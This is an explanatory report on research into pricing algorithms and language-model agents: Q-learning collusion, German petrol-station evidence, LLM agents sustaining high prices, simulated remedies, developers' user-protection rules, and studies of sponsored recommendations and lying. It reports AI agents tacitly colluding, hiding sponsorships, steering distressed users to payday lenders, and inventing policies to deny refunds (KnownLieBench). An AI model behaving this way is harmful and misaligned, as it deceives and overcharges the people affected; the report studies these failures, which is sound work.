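The programs learned very slowly. With mid-range settings, they took 850,000 rounds on average to settle, or about eight years if each round lasted five minutes. But prices began to rise well before that, and a firm could do much of the training in a simulation. Newer algorithms also learn faster. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) used one that chooses from a continuous range of prices. It could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 rounds, or about six months at five minutes each. In 36% of Frick's simulations, learned punishments made one-round price cuts unprofitable. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion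 in Repeated Games* (2026) cites work by Hettich in which programs that used a neural network instead of the table also reached high prices sooner.

Training in a simulation is of limited help in keeping prices high, because what a program learns is specific to its partner. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners that had learned separately, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. The programs kept learning, however, and profits recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso switched learning off before making new pairs, there was no recovery. Prices were 67% of the way from competitive to monopoly levels with the original partners, but only 13% with new ones. Two firms that install finished software from separate sources may therefore compete fairly normally at first, but could drift towards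 high prices if the software keeps learning from the live market.

Both sides in each of these pairs used the same kind of program, which probably made coordination easier. Real competitors may use different kinds, and Clark and Ershov (2023) note in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* that other combinations of algorithms can make a market more or less competitive.

Whether prices stay high also depends on how the programs learn. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites research in which Q-learning programs that experimented enough did not collude. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's summary, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that prices fell to the competitive level when programs designed to maximize only immediate profit also updated their estimates for prices they had not charged. Such programs can work out what a lower price would have earned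 without first charging it.

A longer list of possible prices also makes it harder for the programs to learn to keep prices high. With 100 prices instead of 15 and the same amount of training, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's programs got only 24% of the way to the monopoly price, which corresponds to a profit gain of roughly 37%. Calvano and colleagues still found a gain of 70% with 100 prices, perhaps because they let training continue until the strategies settled.

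It is also unclear how many firms use Q-learning. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* reports no evidence that it is widespread in pricing, while *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) cites two studies as evidence that companies use such algorithms. Firms rarely disclose how their software works, so outsiders can't easily check.

### Prices can rise without any threat

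High prices could last even if the critics are right that the simulated programs have not learned to retaliate. *Learning to Charge More* proves that Q-learning firms can keep prices above the competitive level once they stop experimenting, because they never learn how much they would earn by undercutting. It also gives a minimum probability of this outcome. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso cite a model by Banchio and Mantegazza in which two programs' errors become linked as the programs learn together, and this link alone keeps prices high.

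These explanations all depend on imperfect learning, but a difference in how quickly firms update their prices can raise prices even when both firms make the best possible decisions. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, studied five large online retailers in the United States, using more than three million price observations for seven brands of allergy medicine. Some retailers updated their prices weekly, some daily and some within the hour.

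For example, suppose one firm in Calvano and colleagues' market sets its price for the week, while the other has software that reacts within the hour. If the slow firm charges less, the fast one will soon lower its own price, so the slow firm wins fewer customers than if both had set their prices at once. The slow firm earns the most by charging about 1.64 and letting the other undercut it.

| | Slow firm's price | Fast firm's price | Slow firm's profit | Fast firm's profit | Buyers' surplus |
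|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both set prices at once | 1.47 | 1.47 | 0.223 | 0.223 | 0.715 |
| One firm reacts to the other | 1.64 | 1.55 | 0.237 | 0.295 | 0.608 |

Both firms earn more than they would under ordinary competition, and buyers pay more. The fast firm charges whatever earns it the most that week rather than trying to punish its rival, and the slow firm knows this. In a letter to the UK's competition authority, MacKay and Brown describe slower rivals in this position as having given up on price competition without colluding.

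The data show that retailers update prices at different speeds, but the rise in prices is the model's prediction. The conditions for that rise are common. MacKay and Weinstein (2022) say in *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* that the largest online retailers, including Amazon and Walmart, already use algorithms with the necessary features. These algorithms don't have to learn by trial and error, so the long training times in the Q-learning experiments are not an obstacle.

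Firms can gain more by choosing their algorithms strategically. *Pricing with algorithms* (2022) models two sellers that each commit to an algorithm for a while instead of choosing a price directly. In every equilibrium of that model, at least one seller earns close to the monopoly profit or more. Unlike the speed example, this model allows for collusion, because a firm's threat to respond to a rival's price cut is more credible when the firm can't quickly change its algorithm.

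### German petrol stations

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, which must report their prices and can see their rivals' prices. Pricing software became widely available to them in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the software raised margins, the difference between what a station charges for fuel and what it pays.

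No public record shows which stations bought the software, so the researchers inferred it from sudden changes in stations' pricing. They measured how often a station changed its price each day, how quickly it reacted to competitors, and how it responded to changes in crude oil prices and local weather. For each of these four measures, they found the week when it changed most sharply. If at least two of those weeks fell within four weeks of each other, they counted the station as an adopter. About 20% of stations qualified, according to Clark and Ershov, two of the researchers. The timing supports the method, because most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when the software was reaching the market.

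Stations that adopt the software may already differ from their neighbours, so comparing stations with and without it could mislead. The researchers therefore estimated the software's effect using the share of a brand's stations that had adopted it, which they took as a sign of whether head office was encouraging adoption. This works only if head office affected margins through the software alone. If a brand also changed its pricing policy that summer, that change would distort the result.

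By this method, adopting the software raised margins by roughly 15%. Pump prices rose by a much smaller percentage, because most of the price covers the cost of the fuel. Margins didn't rise at stations with no local competitor, though they should have if the software merely helped stations predict demand.

In markets with two or three stations, margins did not rise when only some of the stations adopted pricing programs. When all of them did, margins rose by almost 40% compared with markets where none had, according to Clark and Ershov. MSI's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), a notice for a talk by Ershov, gives the increase as 30%. The exact size is uncertain, but the pattern suggests that the effect comes from how the programs respond to each other.

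Stations in fully adopting markets also became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to respond to a price rise. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's simulated pairs reacted to both, so the stations' behaviour looks more like retaliation than theirs did. It doesn't prove collusion, because ordinary competitors also match a rival's lower price. But the speed matters, because a station that expects others to match its cut within minutes has little to gain from making one.

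Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the fuel brands or the software companies. They also can't tell whether neighbouring stations used separate programs or the same one. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations adopted software from a single supplier, a2i Systems. If competitors in the same town used it, its design could have kept their prices up without separate programs learning to do so.

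Petrol is also an unusually favourable market for coordination. Canada's competition authority considers algorithmic coordination more likely where prices are easy to see, firms interact often and competitors are few, according to the OECD's *Algorithmic pricing and competition in G7 jurisdictions* (2025). Local petrol markets meet all three conditions. Few studies cover other markets, and *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (2026) still describes direct evidence on algorithms and collusion as scarce.

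## Do language-model pricing agents keep prices high too?

Q-learning programs learn slowly, which is one reason to doubt that they often keep prices high in practice. A firm can instead use a language model to set prices, which needs no training in the market and takes instructions in plain English. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested such agents in Calvano and colleagues' market, where the competitive price is 1.473 and the monopoly price is 1.925.

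Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 each set one firm's price for 300 rounds. Every round, each agent received its costs, a price ceiling, both firms' prices over the last 100 rounds, and its own sales and profits. It also received the plans and insights it had written the round before. The researchers did not tell the agents how demand worked or that the rival was a computer, and the agents could not exchange messages.

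### How the wording changed prices

The researchers compared two sets of instructions. In both, they made long-run profit the top priority and asked the agent to explore different strategies. In the first, they also told the agent not to "take actions which undermine profitability". In the second, they added that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, and they allowed risky or aggressive experiments. They didn't mention collusion, retaliation or price wars in either set.

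Fish and colleagues ran each version 21 times and averaged the last 50 rounds. With the undercutting wording, the price was 1.69 and the firms gained 55% of the extra profit a monopoly would bring. If both firms charge 1.69, buyers' surplus is about 28% lower than at the competitive price. The profitability wording led to even higher prices, some above the monopoly level, and the firms' combined profits were close to a monopolist's.

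A shopkeeper with no wish to collude could have written either version. The undercutting wording did not teach the agents anything new about demand, since agents given the other wording also always answered that a lower price usually sells more. Adding that early profits are better than late ones did not lower prices, which stayed at 1.69, and the agents' plans became 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars.

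Reasoning about avoiding a price war seems to be part of the explanation. The researchers went back to early rounds of finished runs, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had it choose a price again. The price rose by 0.039 on average, about 9% of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. Sentences about undercutting lowered the price by almost the same amount, so erasing the old notes does not by itself explain the effect.

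The agents also responded to each other's price cuts, but weakly. An agent's next price fell by about a tenth of its rival's latest cut with the profitability wording, and by about a fiftieth with the undercutting wording. These are averages from ordinary play, so they don't show how an agent would respond to a large, deliberate cut.

### Why they need no long training

A Q-learning program must learn from scratch that a lower price sells more, while a language model has already learned this from its training text, along with a good deal about how businesses compete. When GPT-4 set prices for a monopolist, it came close to the most profitable price within 100 rounds. If each round lasted five minutes, the 300 rounds of the two-firm experiment would take 25 hours, while Calvano and colleagues' Q-learning programs would take about eight years to settle.

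The agent still learns from the market, but it does so by reading the price history and its own notes. GPT-4 found the monopoly price in 12 of 12 runs with the notes, but in only 6 of 12 without them.

Prices also stayed high with a more capable model. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the profitability wording. The price averaged 1.79, and profits were about halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels.

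### What the agent sees

Asking a large model for every price is expensive, so a firm might consult it less often. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of using Google's Gemini 3 Flash. In the first, as in Fish and colleagues' experiment, the model read the raw history, including its rival's prices, and set one price each round. In the second, it received a summary of how well its own prices had done, without the rival's prices. It then assigned probabilities to 21 possible prices, and the system used those probabilities to draw a price in each of the next 25 or 50 rounds.

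The researchers mainly used a market with stronger competition than Calvano and colleagues'. Two firms sell identical products that cost 0.10 to make, and nobody will pay more than 0.36. The firm that charges less gets every sale, and if their prices are equal, they split the sales. Undercutting should therefore push the price down to between 0.10 and 0.126, and most of the standard learning programs they tested ended up in that range.

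Two raw-history agents kept prices high even in this market. Buyers received 15% of the total surplus, which corresponds to an average price of about 0.32. With two summary agents, buyers received 95%, and the price was about 0.11. The instructions alone can't explain the difference, because the agents that updated every 50 rounds had the same profit-focused wording as the raw-history agents.

To find the cause, Bichler and colleagues changed one feature at a time in Calvano and colleagues' market. Having the model produce a spread of prices instead of a single one left prices at the monopoly level. Hiding the rival's prices roughly halved the rise above the competitive price, and so did replacing the raw history with a summary. With all the changes together, prices were only 13% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. Each version had five runs, and the results varied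 widely, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

A firm that cares only about profit might choose either kind of agent. Against four standard learning programs, the summary agent earned 71–72% of the two firms' combined profit over 2,000 rounds. It did this by undercutting its rivals while they were still experimenting with high prices, and the undercutting also benefited buyers.

### A high price as an anchor

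Prices can stay high even when one agent keeps undercutting the other. Bichler and colleagues paired an agent that worked from raw history with one that worked from summaries but updated every round and could see its rival's prices. After about 45 rounds of low and unstable prices, both agents raised their prices to the top of the range.

The raw-history agent charged the maximum price of 0.36 in each of the last 100 rounds. The other agent matched it about two-thirds of the time and otherwise charged 0.347, the next price down. With 1,000 buyers, the profits are as follows.

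| | Raw-history agent's profit | Other agent's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 0.36 | 130 | 130 |
| The other agent charges 0.347 | 0 | 247 |
| Average over the last 100 rounds | 87 | 169 |
| Both charge 0.126 | 13 | 13 |

The raw-history agent's price acts as an anchor, because the other agent can charge almost as much and still win every sale. The raw-history agent gets only a third of the profit, but that is more than six times what it would earn if both prices fell to 0.126. Buyers paid 0.356 on average, so the undercutting saved them almost nothing.

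In another run, Bichler and colleagues hid the anchor's price from the other agent. That agent could still tell from its own sales that high prices were working, and it followed the anchor upwards. The anchor sometimes undercut it to win back customers, then returned to a high price. The average price fell to 0.26, still far above the competitive level. The researchers ran each of these pairings only once, so the results show how an anchor can work but not how often one appears.

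### When the sellers differ

In most experiments on high prices, every seller uses the same software. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) varied the sellers' patience, information and software, using agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1. They made agents patient or short-sighted by telling them to maximise profit over longer or shorter periods.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
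|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| Two agents with unequal access to past prices | 7% |
| One agent and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| One agent and a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |
| One larger and one smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
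| Five patient agents | 3% |

The results for patience and information fit the theory of tacit collusion. Retaliation does little to deter a short-sighted seller, and a seller that can't see its rival's past prices can't reliably retaliate. The larger and smaller models kept prices high because one led and the other followed.

The effect of patience does not necessarily conflict with Fish and colleagues' finding that a preference for early profits changed nothing. Their agents were still maximising profit over many rounds, so the change was much milder than making an agent short-sighted.

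Differences between companies' models protect buyers less reliably. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) placed low-priced models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek in a four-seller version of the same market and ran each combination 20 times, for 200 rounds each time. The table shows some of the results as profit gain, where 0% is the competitive level and 100% is the monopoly level.

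| Four sellers | Average price | Profit gain | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | 1.33 | 0% | 1.02 |
| Monopoly benchmark | 2.05 | 100% | 0.36 |
| All Claude | 1.91 | 79% | 0.50 |
| All Gemini | 2.29 | 72% | 0.24 |
| All DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% | 0.86 |
| All GPT | 2.62 | −15% | 0.29 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% | 0.35 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 73% | 0.57 |
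| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 33% | 0.81 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% | 0.98 |

Overall, markets that mixed models were not significantly less collusive than markets where every agent used the same model. Prices came closest to the competitive level with one agent from each model, but two Gemini and two Claude agents together earned more than four of either. Each combination was run only 20 times, so the effect of any particular mix is uncertain.

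The GPT agents charged so much that they drove buyers away and earned less than they would have under competition. Their owners would have good reason to fix this failure of direct alignment. The Claude agents also made buyers much worse off, but their owners would see excellent profits.

Gemini kept prices high, but DeepSeek gained more when the two competed. Gemini always opened at 3.00, the highest average opening price of the four models, and stopped cutting its price at a higher level than the others. When two Gemini agents faced two DeepSeek agents, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79, but DeepSeek's profit gain was 87% and Gemini's was 59%. DeepSeek kept its advantage because, after round 30, Gemini answered a new undercut by cutting its own price only about one time in five.

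These rankings may not last, because Lee used each company's cheapest model with its reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. Having more sellers doesn't reliably prevent high prices. In Keppo and colleagues' study, prices with four sellers were 11% above the competitive level, but in Lee's, four Claude agents charged about 44% above it.

### Which remedies worked in simulations?

The simplest remedy is to tell the agents not to collude. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) compared a warning that the market was being monitored with two stronger measures. The agents ran on DeepSeek-V3.1 with Fish and colleagues' two sets of instructions, with seven runs for each combination. The table shows average prices over the last 50 rounds.

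| Remedy | Profitability wording | Undercutting wording | Competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.730 | 1.398 | 1.473 |
| Warning | 1.582 | 1.453 | 1.473 |
| Simulated damages | 1.508 | 1.432 | 1.473 |
| Extra seller | 1.325 | 1.290 | 1.38 |

The warning lowered prices under the profitability wording, but six of the seven runs still ended above the competitive price. With simulated damages, three did. The damages changed the profit that each agent saw:

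profit shown = actual profit − probability of detection × accumulated damages

The probability of detection rose with the market price, and a firm's damages built up as it overcharged. Garra never told the agents about this rule, so they could learn about it only from their lower profits. By the last 50 rounds, the penalty averaged less than 5% of profit under the profitability wording.

This is a small example of internalizing an externality, because the cost to buyers enters the figure the agent is trying to raise. But the simulated regulator knew the competitive price exactly and imposed the penalty at once, whereas a real authority would have to estimate that price and might not impose a fine until years later.

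The extra seller had the largest effect, although it picked random prices around 1.473 and did not try to undercut anyone. A third seller lowers the competitive price to about 1.38, and every run ended below that. In a real market, someone would have to run this extra business and might lose money on it.

Penalties also worked better than a written ban when firms chose how much to sell instead of what to charge. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found that language-model firms divide such a market between them, even without being told to or exchanging messages. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) added a program that monitored the market's public results and penalised signs of coordination under published rules. Severe collusion fell from 50% of 90 runs to 5.6%. A written ban in the agents' instructions did not reliably reduce it.

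Instructions sometimes work. Keppo and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5-mini responded to explicit instructions to avoid collusion, and in the simulated coffee trade a one-sentence instruction stopped two agents' sham deals. A sham deal is a specific act that an agent can refuse, but a ban on collusion is harder to apply when each agent only sets its own price, because no particular price breaks the rule.

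Online marketplaces could also give agents only delayed or summarised market data, as Bichler and colleagues suggest, though the anchor runs show that this would not guarantee competitive prices. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) found that reading an agent's stated reasoning does not reliably reveal pricing above the competitive level.

### From simulations to real markets

These simulated markets are much simpler than most real ones. A handful of sellers each offer one product and set their prices at the same time, and costs never change. Real sellers have stock to clear and many products to price, and their customers may not see every offer. Bichler and colleagues also note that in some commercial systems, an agent proposes price changes for a person to approve, while the agents in these experiments acted alone.

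Some of the simplifications probably make high prices easier to sustain. Fish and colleagues' agents could see every price their rival had charged in the last 100 rounds, and unequal access to such records weakened coordination in Keppo and colleagues' experiment. But Fish and colleagues still found high prices when demand varied at random or one firm had a better product. Real competitors may also be able to message each other, as the vending-machine agents did when they formed their cartel.

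Fish and colleagues cite reports that Delta and Virgin Atlantic have adopted generative AI pricing tools, and that Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, uses language models for pricing. They also cite a study by Adams and co-authors in which firms that adopted AI pricing later raised their markups faster than other firms. That study covers AI pricing in general, and firms that adopt it may differ from the rest in other ways.

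There is still no good field evidence on whether language-model agents raise prices by responding to each other. Keppo and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that the agents were too new to have produced public data at scale, and the later experiments described here all use simulated markets. To run a field study, researchers would need to know which sellers use a language model and what information it receives, and companies rarely disclose either.

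## Do developers' protections for users survive a business that optimises for revenue?

Most businesses that use a language model rent one from a developer. Developers train their models partly to protect users from these businesses. For example, a shop can tell a rented model to recommend only the shop's own products, but the developer may have trained the model to refuse if the shop tells it to lie about them. Such protection is worth little if it fails when honesty costs the shop money, or if the shop can remove it by training the model further.

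### Whose instructions count, and whose interests

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses to train its main Claude models, contains the company's promises to users. The January version was still current in late November. Anthropic's announcement, *Claude's new constitution* (2026), warns that the models may not always live up to the constitution.

Under the constitution, Claude takes instructions only from its principals, which are Anthropic, operators and users. It should also consider the interests of other people, such as the other side in a negotiation.

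Claude should treat an operator much as an employee treats a manager, and follow unexplained instructions if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for them. For example, an airline can tell Claude not to discuss the weather, presumably so that customers don't mistake its remarks for a forecast of delays. Operators can limit what Claude does for users, but they can't direct it to work against users' interests.

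Some protections for users apply by default, whatever the operator wants. Claude should tell users what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere, and give basic safety information when someone's life is at risk. It should not demean users, deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, or help the operator harm users by breaking consumer protection law.

For a business that sells things, the most important of these defaults is that Claude should never deceive users in ways that could really harm them or that they would object to, or manipulate them against their interests. Askell and colleagues give false urgency, threats and exploiting emotions as examples of manipulation. A companion app that begged its user to stay would break this rule. Claude should also avoid encouraging people to use it more than is good for them, which conflicts with any reward for longer conversations.

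People who are not principals get weaker protection than users. Claude should use good judgment about their interests "where relevant", and in a negotiation it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing them. The rule against lying is nearly as strong for them as for users, since Claude should basically never lie to anyone it interacts with. They have less protection against other harms. When an operator's goals conflict with a user's, Claude should normally follow the operator unless that means actively harming the user or causing "significant harm to third parties", so only the harm to third parties has to be significant.

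Protecting users from significant harm doesn't cover the small losses that a revenue metric tends to miss. An extra $2 on a subscription is hardly a significant harm to any one buyer, even if a million people pay it. A pricing agent may also have no users in Anthropic's sense, because the people who pay its prices never talk to it.

A customer who types a complaint into a shop's chat window is a user, but the same customer is probably a non-principal if an agent running the shop reads the complaint in its email. This is because Claude should treat what it receives through its tools as information rather than instructions. The customers who asked the simulated vending machines for refunds were in roughly the same position as the customer whose complaint arrives by email.

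### OpenAI's version

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. The company revised it on 29 October 2026 and introduced the revision in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Its five underlying values are now faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Its layers of authority resemble Anthropic's. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

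Two of the values also cover outsiders. Minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, and care includes considering the circumstances of the people affected. Both are broad enough that they could apply to a competitor or to a buyer who never sees the model, but neither specifies how much revenue a model working for a seller should give up to spare such people a loss.

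Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new Model Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that OpenAI acknowledges its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

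### Instructions, selection and fine-tuning

A business can push a rented model towards revenue in three ways, and the developer's protections work differently in each.

The simplest way for a business to optimise for revenue is to give the model instructions. The developer's protections apply directly in this case, because the model reads each instruction and can refuse it. If a shop tells Claude to invent a deadline for a discount, Claude should decline.

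The business can also select prompts or replies that increase sales. It might test 50 harmless-looking prompts and keep the one that sells most, or have the model draft several replies and show the customer the one with the highest predicted sales. Chai selected replies this way, using predicted engagement instead of sales. The model never receives an improper instruction, so it has nothing to refuse. The developer's training still influences every draft, but not the choice of which one the customer sees.

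Suppose a model writes a false pitch 1% of the time, and the scoring system that chooses which draft to send always ranks false pitches highest. With one draft per customer, 1% of customers get a false pitch. With 16 drafts, about 15% do, and with 64 drafts, about 47%. If only one pitch in 10,000 were false, about one customer in 600 would get a false pitch with 16 drafts. A developer that tests single replies may therefore see a much lower rate of false pitches than the operator's customers do, and reducing that rate from 1% to 0.01% can protect many customers.

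At this stage, these protections depend heavily on the operator's contract. Operators who use Claude must accept Anthropic's usage policies and take responsibility for using it appropriately. But a business that selects for sales may be selecting for lies without knowing it, and the developer may be unaware that any selection is happening.

Fine-tuning goes further because it changes the model that learned the protections. The developer of an open model usually can't control this, since anyone can download the model and train it. A developer that fine-tunes its closed models for customers can inspect the training data and test the result. These checks would catch a file full of obvious fraud more easily than a file of successful sales conversations that includes a few misleading ones.

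### Recommending a dearer flight

Most of the evidence concerns instructions, and much of it comes from advertising. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026, and within six weeks they were reportedly earning revenue at a rate of about $100 million a year (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026, *Just Ask for a Table*). A developer that sells advertisements in its own chatbot is also the operator, so it both writes the rules that protect users and earns the revenue those rules might reduce.

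*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as assistants on a flight-booking site. The system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, included a suggestion to favour airlines that paid the site a commission. Because this was only a suggestion, a model could put the customer first without disobeying.

In the first experiment, the model had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a similar one at little more than half the price. On average, 18 of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. In the second, the customer had already chosen an airline that wasn't a sponsor, and the researchers checked whether the model brought up a sponsored flight anyway. In another experiment, a person in serious financial trouble asked for advice, and the sponsors were payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high cost.

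The table shows results for five of the newer models, averaged over richer and poorer customers and, where possible, over versions with and without step-by-step reasoning.

| Model | Recommended the dearer flight | Brought up a sponsored flight unasked | Hid the sponsorship when it did | Suggested a payday lender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 100% | 37% | 60% or more |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 71% | 69% | 60% or more |
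| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 88% | 89% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 80% | 70% | 60% or more |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 28–90% | 98% | 0–1% |

(The wide range for Claude 4.5 Opus arises because Wu and colleagues give 28–50% in their text and 56–90% in their table of results.)

No model misstated a flight's price, duration or stops. The models favoured the sponsor through what they recommended and left out. Claude 4.5 Opus always gave the sponsored flight's price when it mentioned one, but almost never disclosed that the airline was paying for the mention. It also nearly always kept the payday lenders out of its advice, so a model can accept one kind of sponsorship and refuse a more harmful kind. Anthropic released this model before it published the constitution, so the results don't test the current rules.

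The models recommended the more expensive flight to apparently wealthy customers 64% of the time and to poorer ones 49% of the time. Some recommended it even when the customer could afford only the cheaper flight, and in those cases the models did so 21% of the time on average.

An operator can't be sure that instructing a model to protect customers will work. When Wu and colleagues told the models to act only in the customer's interest, many recommended the sponsored flight less often, but few stopped entirely. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly recommended it more often than without the instruction, in many cases over 90% of the time.

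Maier and colleagues tested how GPT-3.5 Turbo's recommendations changed with the size of the commission and the customer's wealth. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the share of sponsored recommendations by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased it by about 80 points. The model was acting on a hint from the operator, largely regardless of the size of the commission. Training on commissions would reward it for responding to their size.

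### Asking for a comparison table

Users can do something about sponsored recommendations themselves. Maier and colleagues repeated the experiments with GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and ten open models, most of which were not in the original study. They then added one of four short requests to the customer's message.

| Customer's extra request | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
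| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The last request nearly eliminated sponsored recommendations. For GPT-4o, it worked better than any operator-side measure Maier and colleagues tried. One of those measures, an instruction to serve only the customer, reduced the rate from 45% to 26%.

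The table may account for only part of the effect. The request also tells the model to choose the cheapest acceptable flight, and that instruction worked almost as well without a table. Such a clear rule leaves the operator little room to steer the customer. A clear rule is harder to write for a mattress or an insurance policy, where the cheapest option may be a bad one. For the request to work, the customer also has to suspect that the advice is biased, and the model has to know about the better offer.

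The percentages depend on which model grades the replies. GPT-4o classified 47% of the open models' replies as sponsored recommendations, while GPT-4o-mini classified 71% of the same replies that way. The effect of the table request is more certain, because all three graders that Maier and colleagues used put the remaining rate of sponsored recommendations below 2%.

Maier and colleagues didn't try these requests on the payday loan question, and someone who needs money by Friday may not think to ask for a neutral comparison. On that question, the open models promoted a lender in 96% of replies and the OpenAI models in all 200. Those figures may be somewhat too high, because a program counted any reply that contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan", so it would also have counted a warning against such loans. The researchers read 30 replies and estimated that this inflated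 the count by less than 2%, but 30 replies are too few to establish that.

### Lying about what a customer is owed

The airline passenger could at least compare two true prices, but someone asking for a refund often relies on the company's own agent to explain the rules. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) uses a benchmark called KnownLieBench to test whether agents exploit that reliance.

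KnownLieBench has 112 cases in eight areas, including refunds, security deposits, subscription cancellations, health insurance and debt collection. The researchers based each on an actual law or a retailer's published policy. The customer is in the right in 64 cases. In the other 48, the company may properly refuse. These cases test whether the models and the grader can identify a justified refusal.

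To distinguish lies from mistakes, the researchers first asked each model, with no customer present, what the customer was entitled to, and scored a conversation for lying only if the model had answered correctly. The model then dealt with a customer played by GPT-4o-mini, under one of three sets of instructions. The first told it to resolve the request accurately. The second described a business incentive, such as pressure to reduce refunds, without mentioning lies. The third told it to deny the customer's entitlement and make up a reason.

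The researchers tested 18 models. The table shows how often ten of them lied to customers who were in the right, averaged over customers with high, medium and low trust in the agent.

| Model | Business incentive only | Told to lie |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2% | 37% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 4% | 83% |
| Grok 4.3 | 24% | 84% |
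| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 38% | 86% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 44% | 97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53% | 86% |

With the neutral instructions, every reported lie rate was 2.1% or less. With the incentive, the rates ranged from zero to 54%, which was DeepSeek-V4-Pro's highest rate across the levels of trust. A typical lie was an invented company policy. For example, Llama 3.1 8B told a customer entitled to a card refund that people closing their accounts could get only store credit.

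Anthropic's constitution says operators can't direct Claude to deceive users in ways that damage their interests. Anthropic released both Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 after publishing it. Opus 4.8 almost never deceived users this way, but Sonnet 5 did in more than a third of conversations when the operator told it to. A developer's published rule is therefore a poor guide to what any one of its models will do.

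The incentive was also stronger than a plain sales target. In the refund cases, the agent had instructions to avoid paying cash "by any means available to you in the conversation". A model could read that as permission to lie, as it could the vending-machine prompt's instruction that Claude do whatever it took. A milder incentive might produce fewer lies.

Some of the lies were less serious than a flat denial. In about a third of the conversations where the agent lied under the incentive, it mentioned the option the customer was owed at some point, perhaps alongside a made-up fee or deadline. The initial check doesn't show that the model knew those claims were false. Excluding these conversations lowers the average lying rate from 21.9% to 14.7% for the 15 models with the necessary records.

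Customers who trusted the agent fared worst. The 11 models that lied most under the incentive lied about as often to trusting customers as to distrustful ones, but the lies succeeded about 58% of the time with trusting customers and 18% with distrustful ones. A company that relied only on complaints would hear mainly from customers who had caught the lie.

GPT-5.5 told no lies in the 192 incentive conversations where the customer was in the right, but it may still lie occasionally. A model that lied 1% of the time would have about a one-in-seven chance of the same result, if the conversations were independent. A business that used such a model and chose the best-selling of 16 drafts could expose many more than 1% of its customers to lies.

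### Training for the company or for the customer

KnownLieBench also tested fine-tuning, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. Some versions were rewarded when a case ended the way the company wanted, and others when the customer got what they were owed. The training methods were imitation of the best conversations, training on pairs of better and worse conversations, and 50 steps of reinforcement learning. In a separate set of runs, the reward depended on whether GPT-5.1 had detected a lie.

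The table shows the percentage-point change in how often the model lied under the business incentive, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The untrained model lied in about half of the conversations.

| Reward and method | Trained for the company | Trained for the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome, imitation | +1 (−8 to +9) | −11 (−18 to −3) |
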